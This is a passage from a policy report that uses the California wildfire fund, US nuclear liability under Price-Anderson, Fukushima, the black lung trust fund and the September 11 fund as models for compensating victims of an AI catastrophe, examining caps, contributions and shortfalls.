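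The fund had paid nothing for the Eaton fire by the end of June 2026, because Edison had not yet passed the $1 billion threshold. Edison's insurance, which its customers pay for, covers that first billion. The company expected to pass the threshold by the end of September, and the fund agreed to pay it weekly after that so that Edison could keep settling claims without expensive borrowing.

The fund started preparing for those payments within two months of the fire. In February and March 2025 it sold about $4 billion of investments to raise cash, and made a net gain of about $15 million because market movements happened to be favorable. It also moved money from corporate bonds into Treasury securities and shortened the average duration of its holdings from 1.7 years to 1.2.

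### Could one fire take everything?

At the end of June 2026 the fund had $15.1 billion in assets. After subtracting what it owed, including money reserved for the Dixie and Kincade fires, it had about $14.4 billion available for Eaton. The utilities should add $900 million by 2028, and the customer charge due up to 2035 could support about $6.7 billion of borrowing today at 5% interest. Together these sums come to roughly $22 billion. Edison could therefore settle for about $23 billion before the fund ran out, including the first billion, which the fund doesn't cover.

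The administrator has not estimated the total claims. Forecasters have mostly estimated insured losses, which are easier to model. The California Catastrophe Response Council lists figures from the consultancy Milliman, the ratings and modeling company Moody's and the data company Verisk, along with a reported figure from Verisk's claims service, PCS. Insurers that pay for burned houses can claim the money back from Edison, which is called subrogation. Edison's first two subrogation settlements averaged 55 cents for every dollar the insurers had paid. The table applies that rate to each figure and shows how much of the $23 billion would be left for everyone else.

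| Source | Insured losses | Insurers' share at 55% | Left for other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | $7–12 billion | $3.9–6.6 billion | $16.4–19.1 billion |
| Verisk | $8–10 billion | $4.4–5.5 billion | $17.5–18.6 billion |
| PCS | $15.2 billion | $8.4 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Milliman | $13.7–22.8 billion | $7.5–12.5 billion | $10.5–15.5 billion |

The other claims include those for uninsured property, lost business, deaths and public costs. The highest estimate KESQ gives for the total loss is $45 billion. If that estimate and the PCS figure are right, these claims would come to about $30 billion, and the fund would run out unless Edison settled them for less than half their value.

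The total could also be much lower. Edison's offers average about $141,000 per claimant, and paying 38,000 plaintiffs that amount would cost $5.4 billion. But that average may be too low for the plaintiffs, because about half of the program's claims are for smoke, soot or ash, and the people who chose to sue may have lost more. On this evidence, the fund could have several billion dollars left, or it could run out before Edison has settled every claim.

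If the fund ran out, victims could still be paid, because they have claims against Edison itself. Edison would have to find the money elsewhere and could then ask the commission to let it charge customers, as PG&E is doing now. S&P cut Edison's credit rating to BBB-minus, the lowest investment grade, in September 2025, partly because the fund was smaller than expected, according to United Policyholders' *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund*.

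### An $18 billion account with no money in it

California responded with another law, SB 254, which Newsom signed on September 19, 2025. It closed the original fund to later fires and created a separate account for them, with a planned $18 billion. People harmed by the Eaton fire have no claim on the new account. Any money left in the original fund after their claims are paid moves to the new account.

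Legislators passed the bill before they knew whether the Eaton fire would qualify for the fund, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2025). Customers and shareholders are each to provide half of the $18 billion:

| Source | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, through a longer charge on bills | $9 billion | 2036–2045 |
| Shareholders, at $300 million a year | $5.1 billion | 2029–2045 |
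| Shareholders, in one further payment | $3.9 billion | Only if large claims make it necessary |

The new account was empty in August 2026. If a utility starts a catastrophic fire in 2027, the state will have to pay for it mostly by borrowing against charges that customers won't begin to pay until 2036. The commission has to approve extending the charge before the state can borrow against it.

The administrator can start that process until the end of 2028, after which the legislature would have to pass another law. In August the administrator told the council that it planned to start early, so that the state would not be arranging bonds just after a fire, when lenders would be most nervous.

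To do so, it has to determine that the fund would otherwise need a plan to wind up, which state law requires when the fund is within three years of running out. Yet in a draft annual report presented at the same meeting, the administrator concluded that the fund was not that close, mainly because the new account existed. The two positions are compatible because the report assumes that the new money arrives, while the determination is about what would happen without it. But a legislator who read only the annual report could easily think the fund was safer than it was.

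SB 254 also ordered the study that produced the $36 billion estimate. The study treats the new account as a stopgap, and its options for replacing or reforming the system include a permanent fund, a state insurance program for utilities and faster payments to survivors. It also proposes ending inverse condemnation for fires that utilities cause, so that a utility would pay only if it had been negligent, according to *California Earthquake Authority Weighs In on Inverse Condemnation*, an article by the law firm Nossaman. *Wildfire report ups pressure on California to overhaul insurance, utilities* (von Kaenel, 2026) points out that the hardest question, who should bear the cost, is still for politicians to decide.

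Governor Newsom wanted to limit or abolish insurers' right to recover money from utilities, but talks with legislators had collapsed by September 2026. The Public Utilities Commission then concluded that the existing system was "not sustainable". PG&E postponed $2 billion of spending planned for 2027, which its executives blamed on the failed talks, and warned that this could delay connections to new housing. PG&E (2026) said in its October results that California still needed "a durable wildfire liability framework". Passing one before Newsom leaves office in January would require a special session of the legislature.

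### Does the fund make utilities less careful?

Even if the commission found Edison entirely at fault for the Eaton fire, its shareholders would repay at most $4.3 billion, less than a fifth of a $23 billion bill. Once they reached that cap, they would repay nothing more through the review for a worse fire. This recreates part of the judgment-proof problem, even though the company is still solvent.

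Consumer groups think the actual penalty will be even smaller, because the commission is too friendly to utilities. Similarly, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies told investors in November that the commission was "oriented toward protecting utilities from wildfire liabilities". The commission says it examines utilities' requests thoroughly and refuses costs they cannot justify. Jamie Court, president of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, wants shareholders to pay when a utility's negligence causes a fire.

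Utilities reply that the law already makes them pay for fires they could not reasonably have prevented. If investors fear unlimited liability, utilities pay more to borrow, and customers pay more for safer equipment. The commission makes a similar argument. The argument is a good reason to protect a careful utility from ruin, but a weaker reason to cap what a negligent utility repays.

Insurers' lobbyists called Newsom's proposal a bailout. If insurers had no right to recover their payments, Edison would save about $8.4 billion, based on the PCS estimate. Insurers would have to absorb that amount or charge homeowners for it, so they have a financial stake in the dispute. Some survivors have urged the state to focus on preventing fires instead of arguing over who pays. Joy Chen, who runs a survivors' network and whose own home suffered smoke damage, asked after the official finding, "The real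 question is who pays?"

The Eaton fire is weak evidence that the fund made Edison careless, because the company had left the unused line standing for 48 years before the fund existed. PG&E had no such fund in 2017 and 2018, and the threat of ruin did not prevent the fires that bankrupted it. However, Edison changed its instructions for grounding idle lines within about a month of the Eaton fire. If that change was as simple as it sounds, Edison could have made it years earlier, but the prospect of repaying billions of dollars had not prompted it to.

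Utilities have other reasons to be careful. Edison faces a criminal investigation, and PG&E paid $55 million in a settlement that ended criminal charges over the Kincade fire. Utilities can also ask customers to pay for safety work. San Diego Gas & Electric wants to raise bills by 3.7%, largely to pay for drone inspections. An AI developer usually has to pay for extra testing out of its own revenue, so a low cap on repayment could weaken its incentive to be careful more than it weakens a utility's.

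### If one AI developer used up the fund

Edison's shareholders have put about $3 billion into California's fund, and Edison could take out $20 billion or more. PG&E's shareholders have put in twice as much, but the original money no longer covers them for any future fire. In an AI fund with three large contributors, one developer's disaster could likewise use up the money the others put in. Capping the payout for any one disaster would leave money for the next, but the first victims would receive less. The alternative is to make the surviving developers pay in again, even though they were not at fault.

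California's way of paying claims would also work badly for a bankrupt AI company. The utility pays victims first and then collects from the fund, so it has to stay in business. PG&E was still bankrupt when the Kincade fire started, so the law lets the fund pay only 40% of the claims above the threshold, or about $130 million instead of $325 million. PG&E recovered and could cover the difference. An AI fund meant to solve the judgment-proof problem would need to pay victims directly when the developer could not.

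An AI fund could also be harder to replenish. California can borrow against decades of electricity bills, but its legislature still took eight months to authorize an account that won't receive its first scheduled payment until almost five years after the fire. The law creating an AI fund could set the size and timing of replacement contributions in advance, and start collecting them when estimated claims passed a fixed share of the balance. Otherwise, developers would negotiate their contributions after a disaster and could threaten to cancel data centers, much as PG&E has warned that it may delay connecting new housing.

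## Nuclear accidents: charging the industry after the event

If a nuclear accident in the United States caused more than $500 million of damage, the owners of every large commercial reactor in the country would have to help pay for it. They could owe up to about $166 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened and whoever caused it, but they keep the money until such an accident occurs. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments set these terms in advance so that Congress wouldn't have to negotiate contributions after a disaster, as California's legislature did. Japan had no such arrangement when three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, and had to create one within months.

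### Who pays, and how fast

Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. All the policies come from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that each take a share of every loss.

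Once claims exceed $500 million, reactor owners pay a "retrospective premium", which is charged after the accident. The premium is the same for every reactor, up to $158.0 million each, plus a surcharge of up to 5% if the premiums don't cover the claims.

| Source | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance at the site | one policy | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 reactors × $158.0 million | $15.0 billion |
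| Surcharge | 95 reactors × $7.9 million | $0.8 billion |
| Total | | $16.3 billion |

Trout and colleagues put the industry's layer at about $13 billion, which was right a few years ago. They cite *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the commission. Its figure of $12.9 billion is 94 reactors multiplied by a charge of $137.6 million each, including the surcharge. The same calculation now gives about $15.8 billion, mostly because the commission has raised the charge to keep up with inflation.

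Collecting the full $16.3 billion would take nearly seven years, because the law limits the retrospective premium to $24.7 million per reactor per year, or about $2.3 billion for the whole industry. With the site's insurance, $2.8 billion would be available in the first year. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the limit protects reactor owners but could slow payments to the public.

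If a court finds that claims may exceed the total, insurers and owners can pay out only 15% of it, about $2.4 billion, before the court approves a plan for dividing the rest. The plan must reserve money for illnesses that appear later. After a serious release of radiation, people have three years to claim from the time they knew, or should have known, about their injury and its cause. Congress removed the overall deadline in 1988, so someone who falls ill 25 years after the accident may still be paid.

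Claimants don't have to prove fault after a serious release of radioactive material. They also don't have to work out which of the companies that designed, built and ran the reactor to sue, because the operator's cover extends to anyone else who is legally liable. In return, ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. Insurers are now introducing similar exclusions for AI, but no other scheme pays for the harms they exclude.

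Charging after the event appeals to reactor owners mainly because it is cheap. In 2019 American Nuclear Insurers charged $30,000 per reactor to administer the industry layer and cover possible defaults. If owners instead had to set aside $15.8 billion in advance and gave up returns of 6% a year by keeping it in government bonds, this would cost them about $950 million a year, or $10 million per reactor. The 6% is the same gap in returns assumed earlier for AI developers.

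If some owners fail to pay after one accident, American Nuclear Insurers will advance up to $30 million and can then recover the money from them with interest. That is only a little more than one reactor's yearly payment, so the scheme depends on nearly every owner paying.

### How the government handed over the risk

In 1957 private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover, though that was four times the most they had ever offered another American industry. The government agreed to pay the next $500 million of claims itself. Operators owed nothing above the combined $560 million. Manufacturers and electricity companies had said they would probably stay out of nuclear power without some limit on liability.

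Congress added the industry layer in 1975, at $5 million per reactor. Each newly licensed reactor then reduced the government's promised share by $5 million. When the commission licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the industry's $400 million and the insurers' $160 million added up to the original $560 million, and the government's share fell to zero.

| Year | Insurers | Industry | Government | Total |
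|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | none | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | none | $560 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $7.1 billion | none | $7.3 billion |
| 2020 | $450 million | $12.9 billion | none | $13.4 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.8 billion | none | $16.3 billion |

The government was able to leave the scheme and industry to take over from taxpayers partly because inflation had reduced the real value of victims' protection. In 2019 dollars, the $560 million was worth about $5 billion in 1957 but only $1.5 billion in 1982, a fall of 70%. Congress addressed this in 1988 by raising the charge to $63 million per reactor and linking it to inflation.

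Private insurers never took over much of the risk. The $60 million they offered in 1957 was worth about $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the $450 million they were offering in 2020. Nearly all of the growth in coverage came from reactor owners agreeing to pay for one another's accidents. This weakens the case for expecting insurers to cover AI catastrophes once they have a few decades of experience, although nuclear insurers had very few large losses to learn from.

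The old indemnity still applies to reactors with a capacity below 100 megawatts. Their total liability is still $560 million, and the government pays whatever their insurance doesn't cover, up to that limit. The company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Even with all six, a combined capacity of 462 megawatts, the plant would need at most $74 million of insurance and would owe nothing to the industry layer.

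### What Congress promises above the cap

Operators owe nothing beyond the $16.3 billion, so if total losses were larger, victims would depend on Congress for the rest. In 1975 Congress said it would "take whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" after such a disaster. In 1988 it set a goal of "full and prompt compensation" and a procedure for reaching it. The commission surveys the damage, and the president sends Congress an estimate of the cost, a compensation plan and suggestions for funding it.

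Congress would then have to vote for the plan. The original indemnity obliged the government to pay, but today's promise only obliges it to consider paying. Arceneaux and colleagues say the promise is neither an indemnity nor a government guarantee. The law also doesn't specify who would provide the money, so Congress could use taxes, charge the nuclear industry again or do nothing. Wisconsin's supreme court called a state's promise to its medical injury fund "illusory" for similar reasons, even though that promise named a sum.

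The promise could matter a great deal. Arceneaux and colleagues collected reactor owners' estimates of what the most severe accidents could cost people and businesses outside the plant. The estimates ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. If valid claims reached $57 billion, the existing layers would pay 29% of the total.

Even so, in 2019 the American scheme had more private money available than the next ten largest national schemes combined. France had 56 reactors but only about $800 million from non-governmental sources, because its operators had no comparable duty to pay after an accident. China required $48 million.

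### Three Mile Island and the premium refunds

The largest test of the system came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released very little radiation and had no detectable effects on health. But the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, and the insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours. They advanced money for food and lodging and asked people to return what they didn't use, and people sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

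The lawsuits lasted until 2003. The insurers spent about $71 million, about half of the $140 million of insurance available at the time. They spent $42 million on compensation and $29 million on legal and other expenses. According to the Congressional Research Service, no American nuclear accident has cost more than the first layer, so reactor owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium.

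The scheme's record therefore provides good evidence that the insurance layer works but almost none about the industry layer. Nobody knows whether owners would pay promptly or dispute what they owed in court, or whether Congress would excuse them from paying if several were in financial trouble.

The insurance layer has also been an expensive way to compensate people. From 1957 to 2018, American Nuclear Insurers handled claims from 243 alleged incidents, some under policies that the Price-Anderson Act doesn't require. The insurer spent about $522 million, including $371 million on investigating and fighting the claims. Ten class actions accounted for $291 million of those expenses. Many claims involved illnesses that people blamed on years of exposure to low levels of radiation.

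The insurers say that, apart from the economic losses settled after Three Mile Island, these class actions had no legal basis. They have an interest in saying so, but it is hard to prove that radiation caused a particular cancer, because cancer is common without it. Claims that months of conversations with a chatbot caused a psychosis could be just as costly to dispute. Legal costs generally come out of the same insurance limit as compensation, so a long dispute leaves less money for successful claimants.

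In most years, reactor owners have got back much of what they paid in premiums. About three-quarters of each premium goes into a reserve for claims, and ten years later the insurers refund part of it, depending on the whole industry's losses. In 2018 they refunded just over $53 million, or 92% of the reserve payments made in 2008. Over the scheme's history to that point, they had refunded 62%. The share was lowest for payments made in 1989, at just over a fifth.

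The refunds give owners a reason to care about how other companies run their reactors, since one operator's accident reduces everyone's refund. Each plant's premium also depends on its own safety record. The arrangement settles in advance who gets any money left over, which Pennsylvania and its doctors spent years disputing in court. But the insurers keep the investment income, about half of what they earn from these risks, so the owners are in effect lending them money interest-free for ten years.

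Fund B, the hypothetical fund for a $100 billion disaster, couldn't safely refund contributions as the nuclear scheme does. If it returned each year's contributions after ten years, it would never hold more than about $10 billion. The nuclear scheme can afford refunds because its money for a catastrophe comes from the retrospective premium.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say the cap lets nuclear companies avoid paying for the worst accidents they could cause, which makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Supporters answer that victims get an assured source of money, which they might not get by suing a bankrupt operator. Trout and colleagues add that the scheme has earned the government modest net revenue.

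That revenue is weak evidence against a subsidy, for the same reason that we can't infer much about Fund B's risk from its quiet years. Even if there had been a 1-in-1,000 chance every year of an accident costing $57 billion, the country would have had a 93% chance of avoiding one from 1957 to 2025.

On the same figures, the subsidy could be fairly small. Losses above the cap would come to about $41 billion in the accident, or $41 million a year on average. That is roughly $430,000 a year for each of the 95 reactors, less than half the average insurance premium for a site with one reactor. However, an insurer would want considerably more than the average loss to take on such an uncertain risk, and the true probability of the accident could be much higher or lower. If Congress chose not to cover the losses above the cap, the victims would provide the subsidy.

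The cap probably does less to encourage carelessness at a nuclear plant than it would at an AI company. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers spent on claims and lawsuits, and the company lost the reactor. An operator has strong reasons to prevent a meltdown even if it never has to compensate anyone. But if someone used an AI model to build a weapon, the developer would still have the model, although it might lose customers or a government might make it withdraw the model.

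The cap's effect also depends on how much the company is worth. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes capped liability for AI developers on the nuclear model, with the cap well above what they could otherwise pay. A cap of $16 billion would make no difference to a developer worth $10 billion, which couldn't pay more anyway, but it would remove almost all of the liability that a developer worth $1 trillion could pay.

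The critics have not persuaded Congress. In 2024 it gave the commission another 40 years, until the end of 2065, to bring new reactors into the scheme. A 2021 draft of the commission's report had recommended only ten more years, so that Congress could reconsider the law as older reactors closed and new designs appeared. Existing reactors would have kept their protection in either case.

### Fukushima and unlimited liability

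On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant from Japan's electricity grid. A tsunami about 45 feet high then flooded the site and damaged its backup generators. Three reactors overheated, and their cores melted to some degree.

Japanese law set no limit on the liability of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), but required only about 120 billion yen of financial cover ($1.4 billion at the exchange rate of the time). Damages to the public have since exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The required cover was less than 2% of that amount. A broader estimate of the accident's cost, which includes decontamination, replacement electricity and damage to reputations, exceeds $200 billion.

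TEPCO could not have paid such sums by itself. In May 2011 it accepted the government's terms for support, which required it to compensate people without an upper limit, cut its costs as far as possible and cooperate with an investigation of its management. The government created a new body to get money to victims quickly and gave it special bonds worth 5 trillion yen, about $60 billion, which it could turn into cash whenever TEPCO needed to pay claims. Electricity companies with nuclear plants, including TEPCO, also had to contribute.

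Letting TEPCO go bankrupt would have punished its shareholders and lenders more. But people who had fled their homes would have had to compete with the lenders for whatever was left, much as wildfire victims did when PG&E went bankrupt. Somebody also had to keep the damaged reactors cool and supply electricity to the Tokyo region. By keeping TEPCO in business, the government preserved a company that could process claims and use its future income to pay for them.

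The cost fell on several groups. TEPCO's shareholders lost much of their stake, and in 2012 the state put 1 trillion yen into the company in return for a majority of its voting shares. The other nuclear companies and their customers helped to pay for an accident they had not caused. Taxpayers provided most of the cash at the start and took the risk that the industry would not repay it. Even without interest, contributions of 200 billion yen a year would take 25 years to repay the original 5 trillion.

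Japan ended up with something like the American industry layer, but the other companies had no chance to plan for it. They also had to start paying as Japan was shutting down its remaining reactors for maintenance and safety checks. By May 2012 none was running, and their owners had to buy fuel for other power stations while still paying to maintain the reactors.

In a similar accident in the United States, with three reactors failing at one site, owners would owe a separate retrospective premium for each reactor. The Congressional Research Service calculates that this would raise the cap from $16.3 billion to $47.8 billion. That is still only about half of the damages at Fukushima.

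The yearly limit would also triple, to about $74 million per reactor. Arceneaux and colleagues found that the companies they examined could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year. Above $50 million, smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay. The American scheme could therefore start to lose contributions well before it had raised half of what Fukushima's victims needed.

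Unlimited and capped liability may differ little in practice. TEPCO was liable for all the damage but could pay only with the state's help. An American operator would owe a fixed amount, and victims would need the state's help for the rest. Japan's rule did give victims a legal claim to full compensation while politicians argued about who would provide the money.

### Ninety-five reactors and five developers

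Suppose Congress copied the industry layer for AI and divided it equally among five developers. The table compares their payments with those for 95 reactors, assuming each contributor pays over seven years. In the last column, the developer that caused the disaster has gone bankrupt.

| | 95 reactors | Five developers | Four developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of $16 billion | $168 million | $3.2 billion | $4 billion |
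| Payment per year | $24 million | $457 million | $571 million |
| Share of $100 billion | $1.1 billion | $20 billion | $25 billion |
| Payment per year | $150 million | $2.9 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Money lost if one more fails to pay | 1% | 20% | 25% |

The comparison exaggerates the difference because one company can own several reactors. A company with 20 reactors would owe about $3.3 billion after an accident, slightly more than one of the five developers would. The number of companies that could default is therefore well below 95.

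In good times, the AI industry could easily pay $16 billion. Trout and colleagues cite a projection that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, and $16 billion is 4% of that. A $100 billion disaster would be harder to pay for, especially for developers without another large business. Google could use its advertising income, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more heavily on selling AI.

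The yearly limit would need to change too. If each of the five developers paid at most $24.7 million a year, the limit for each reactor, they would raise $124 million a year and take 130 years to reach $16 billion. A limit of $500 million would cut that to between six and seven years. Victims would still have to wait, unless the government or a bank lent money to the fund against the later payments.

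Legislators would also have to decide what to count when setting the charge. The nuclear rules produce some odd results even though a reactor has a license and a known capacity. Six 120-megawatt reactors at one plant count as a single reactor and owe $166 million between them, but would owe nearly $1 billion if counted separately. AI models are much easier to split, merge or rename. A charge per model would encourage developers to release fewer, larger ones. A charge based on revenue would avoid this, though revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are.

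Nuclear power and AI also differ politically. Governments accepted some of the risk of nuclear power because they wanted the electricity. Tran asks whether the public should underwrite private AI companies in the same way when the public benefit is less clear.

### Paying during a shutdown

An accident can reduce every contributor's income before the first payment falls due. If regulators found a flaw in a reactor design, they might close every plant that shared it. Around 2021, 19 of the 95 American reactors in the scheme had the same basic design and containment as the Fukushima units. Closing them would put about $3.2 billion of the industry layer in doubt, although most of their owners would have other power stations or customers to fall back on.

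AI developers might have a harder time. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and $45 billion in costs. The remaining $5 billion comfortably covers paying $457 million a year towards a disaster that a rival caused. Then a government suspends similar models for three months while it investigates, and the developer loses $12.5 billion in revenue. If its costs stay the same, it ends the year $7.5 billion short before it has paid anything to victims.

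In this example, the suspension costs the developer 27 times as much as the yearly payment. Reducing the payment would do little to save the company, but it would take money from people who needed it. Lost confidence could have a similar effect to a suspension, without any order from a regulator. Trout and colleagues warn that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every frontier developer's reputation.

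A government might also hesitate to order a necessary shutdown if the companies had to keep earning money to pay victims. Japan had a version of this conflict after 2012. The state held most of TEPCO's voting rights and was counting on the nuclear industry to repay it, but it also had to decide whether the industry's reactors were safe enough to restart.

The law could reduce the danger by requiring checks on contributors' finances before a disaster. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures damage to American nuclear plants, can charge its members up to ten times their annual premium after a large loss, though it has never had to. To make sure they could pay, it requires each member to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral, according to the ratings agency AM Best.

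A rating can fall quickly after an accident, so collateral is the safer protection. But if each of the five developers had to set aside $3.2 billion in government bonds, they would lose most of the advantage of paying later. A smaller amount of collateral equal to two yearly payments, about $914 million per developer, would give victims $4.6 billion even if all five stopped earning money at once.

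The law would also have to stop developers from escaping the charge by shutting down. The commission has let the owners of some retired reactors leave the industry layer as the danger from the site falls, but one closed reactor, at San Onofre in California, still counts towards the 95. An AI law could keep a developer in the scheme as long as other people were using its models. This would work for a company that had stopped training new models but still had money. If a company had released a model for anyone to download and then gone out of business, the model could remain in use for years with nobody left to charge.

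## Funds that ran short: black lung and the September 11 attacks

By the time a miner is disabled by black lung disease, the coal company responsible may have gone out of business. The US Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays such miners, using a tax on coal. The tax has not raised enough money, so the fund has borrowed from the Treasury almost every year since 1979. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which pays people made ill by the 2001 attacks, had a fixed sum from Congress. When that sum proved too small in 2019, the fund cut awards.

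### A tax on each ton of coal

Black lung is an incurable scarring of the lungs that miners get from breathing coal dust, usually over many years. The last company to employ a disabled miner generally has to pay a monthly benefit and the miner's medical costs. The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays when that company no longer exists or doesn't pay, and it also covers miners who left the industry before 1970. In 2023, monthly benefits ranged from $738 for a miner with no dependents to $1,476 for one with three or more (Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo, 2023, *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund*).

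Congress set up the black lung fund in 1978 to move the cost of benefits from taxpayers to the coal industry, but the original tax was far too low. In fiscal 1980 the fund took in $251 million and spent $726 million on benefits and administration, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2018). The shortfall arose partly because the fund had to support miners who had stopped work before the tax existed and repay the Treasury for benefits going back to 1974.

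A 1970s proposal would have let the Labor Department adjust the tax so that it always covered the black lung fund's costs. Congress chose fixed rates instead, and has had to pass a new law each time it wanted to raise or extend them.

| Rates from | Underground coal, per ton | Surface coal, per ton | Limit, as a share of the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $0.50 | $0.25 | 2% |
| 1982 | $1.00 | $0.50 | 4% |
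| 1986 | $1.10 | $0.55 | 4.4% |
| January 2019 | $0.50 | $0.25 | 2% |
| January 2020 | $1.10 | $0.55 | 4.4% |
| January 2022 | $0.50 | $0.25 | 2% |
| October 2022 | $1.10 | $0.55 | 4.4% |

The tax fell in 2019 and 2022 because Congress let the temporary higher rates expire. The fund lost more than half of its usual tax on each ton for a total of 21 months. The higher rates are now permanent, but they are the same as in 1986, and inflation has cut their value by about two-thirds.

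### Borrowing to pay interest

During its first decade, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund borrowed mostly through 30-year loans, at rates between 6.5% and 13.9%. Interest payments in 1985 equaled about half of its revenue. By 1989 it owed more than $3 billion, even though Congress had doubled the coal tax that financed it and temporarily suspended interest.

The black lung fund's revenue covered benefits and administration in every year but one from 1990 to 2017. By 2017, the fund had collected more in total than it had spent on them. Yet its debt passed $10 billion in 2008 because it kept borrowing to pay the interest on its loans from the 1980s. A $3 billion loan left unpaid at just under 7% a year would have grown by about as much.

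In 2008 Congress spent about $6.5 billion to cancel part of the black lung fund's debt, and refinanced the rest at rates between 1.4% and 4.5%. The debt fell from $10.4 billion to $6.2 billion in a year. Officials projected that the coal tax would pay off the remainder by 2040, but they had overestimated future coal sales. American coal production fell from about 1.2 billion tons in 2008 to 728 million in 2016 as customers switched to other sources of energy.

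The fund now repays each year's short-term loans by taking out larger ones. Its debt was $4.6 billion in September 2021, according to Szymendera and colleagues. By September 2026 it had probably reached about $5.6 billion. That estimate combines $3.8 billion in short-term loans, a figure from the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, with the $1.8 billion that should be left of the older debt after five years of scheduled repayments.

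The official projections are getting worse. In fiscal 2024, receipts paid for all benefits and administration and covered 31% of interest and bond repayments, helped by unusually large collections from mine operators. In 2025 they covered 10% of interest and bond repayments. The Department of Labor's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* forecast 15% for 2026, but a year later the department lowered that to 2%. For fiscal 2027 it expects receipts to cover no interest and only 44% of benefits. The fund would owe $291 million in interest that year, two and a half times the $115 million in expected benefits.

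Miners still get their benefits in full, because Congress lets the fund borrow whatever it needs to pay them. But members of Congress have cited the fund's debt as a reason to block higher benefits for survivors, according to WKYU's *New federal rule seeks to protect black lung victim funds* (2024).

Many more claims may also be coming. In tests over the past five years, almost one in three central Appalachian miners with at least 25 years underground had black lung, up from fewer than one in ten in 1999, according to KFF Health News' *Black Lung Disease Remains a Threat*. With the easier coal gone, miners are cutting through more sandstone, which produces a more toxic dust. Some of these miners will need benefits for decades, and by then there may be much less coal to tax.

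### Bankrupt companies with too little collateral

A coal company can buy insurance for its black lung claims or, with the Labor Department's approval, promise to pay them itself. A self-insured company has to post collateral, such as a bond or securities, for the government to use if the company fails.

Three self-insured coal companies filed for bankruptcy between 2014 and 2016 with too little collateral, leaving the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund responsible for an estimated $865 million in benefits, according to GAO. That is more than seven times what the fund expects to pay in benefits in fiscal 2027. The Department of Labor had first estimated no more than $325 million. It raised the estimate partly because miners were winning more of their claims and treatment had become more expensive, and partly because it had underestimated future claims against one of the companies, Patriot Coal.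 Collateral equal to the full first estimate would have covered less than 40% of the later one.

Brookings (2021) pointed out that a fall in coal production reduces the fund's tax revenue and also bankrupts coal companies, which adds to the fund's liabilities.

In December 2024 the Labor Department issued a rule requiring self-insured companies to post collateral for 100% of their expected claims, down from the 120% it had originally proposed. Some companies had been holding collateral for as little as 3%, according to a background document cited by WKYU. A lawyer for two self-insured companies, Alpha Natural Resources and Warrior Met Coal, called the rule "arbitrary, capricious" and bad policy. Alpha was one of the three companies whose bankruptcies had cost the fund so much.

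Requiring a company to post full collateral at short notice may bankrupt it sooner, leaving the fund with the claims the collateral was meant to cover. The rule lets companies build up their collateral gradually, which makes this less likely but leaves the fund exposed for longer.

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, according to the Department of Labor's *Black Lung Benefits Act*, but it's unclear whether anyone has enforced it. Bloomberg Government's *DOL Ignoring Biden's Black Lung Benefits Rule, Democrats Say* (2025) reported that House Democrats Bobby Scott and Ilhan Omar had asked the department for proof of enforcement. In a 2026 follow-up letter, Scott and Omar complained that the department had only pointed to its plan to explore alternatives.

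On July 30, 2026, the department proposed new rules on how much collateral companies must post and what kinds it will accept. Scott objected that the proposal would bring back a complicated formula that the department had struggled to enforce, according to the House Committee on Education and Workforce Democrats' *Scott Slams Trump Administration Failing to Hold Coal Operators Accountable* (2026). The public comment period closed on September 28. The department doesn't appear to have issued a final replacement by early December, so the 100% requirement seems to remain formally in effect.

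The fund could still take on much more liability. The consultancy Milliman estimated that coal companies and their insurers owed about $9.3 billion for black lung at the end of 2021. Insurers would still pay their part if a coal company failed, but if even a tenth of the total moved to the fund, it would cost the fund more than the three earlier bankruptcies did.

### The September 11 fund's late claims

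The first September 11 fund closed in 2004. According to the Department of Justice, it had paid more than $7 billion to the families of over 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured. But many illnesses linked to the attacks took years to appear. Congress reopened the fund in 2011 with $2.775 billion and later raised the total to $7.375 billion. All of this was public money, so there were no contributors who could be asked to pay more.

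Claims on the September 11 fund grew faster than it could afford. The Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* lists the main causes as more deaths, more cancers and more claims from people who had not taken part in the emergency response. By February 2019, nearly 40,000 people had applied and about 19,000 claims were pending, according to the Associated Press's *9/11 fund running out of money for those with illnesses* (2019).

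Rupa Bhattacharyya, the special master who ran the fund, estimated that paying everyone in full would take $12 billion, Voice of America reported. The fund had already awarded about $5 billion, so it had $2.375 billion left for claims of roughly $7 billion, or 34 cents on the dollar. She decided to pay everyone something, but in unequal shares:

| Claimant | Share of the full award |
|---|---|
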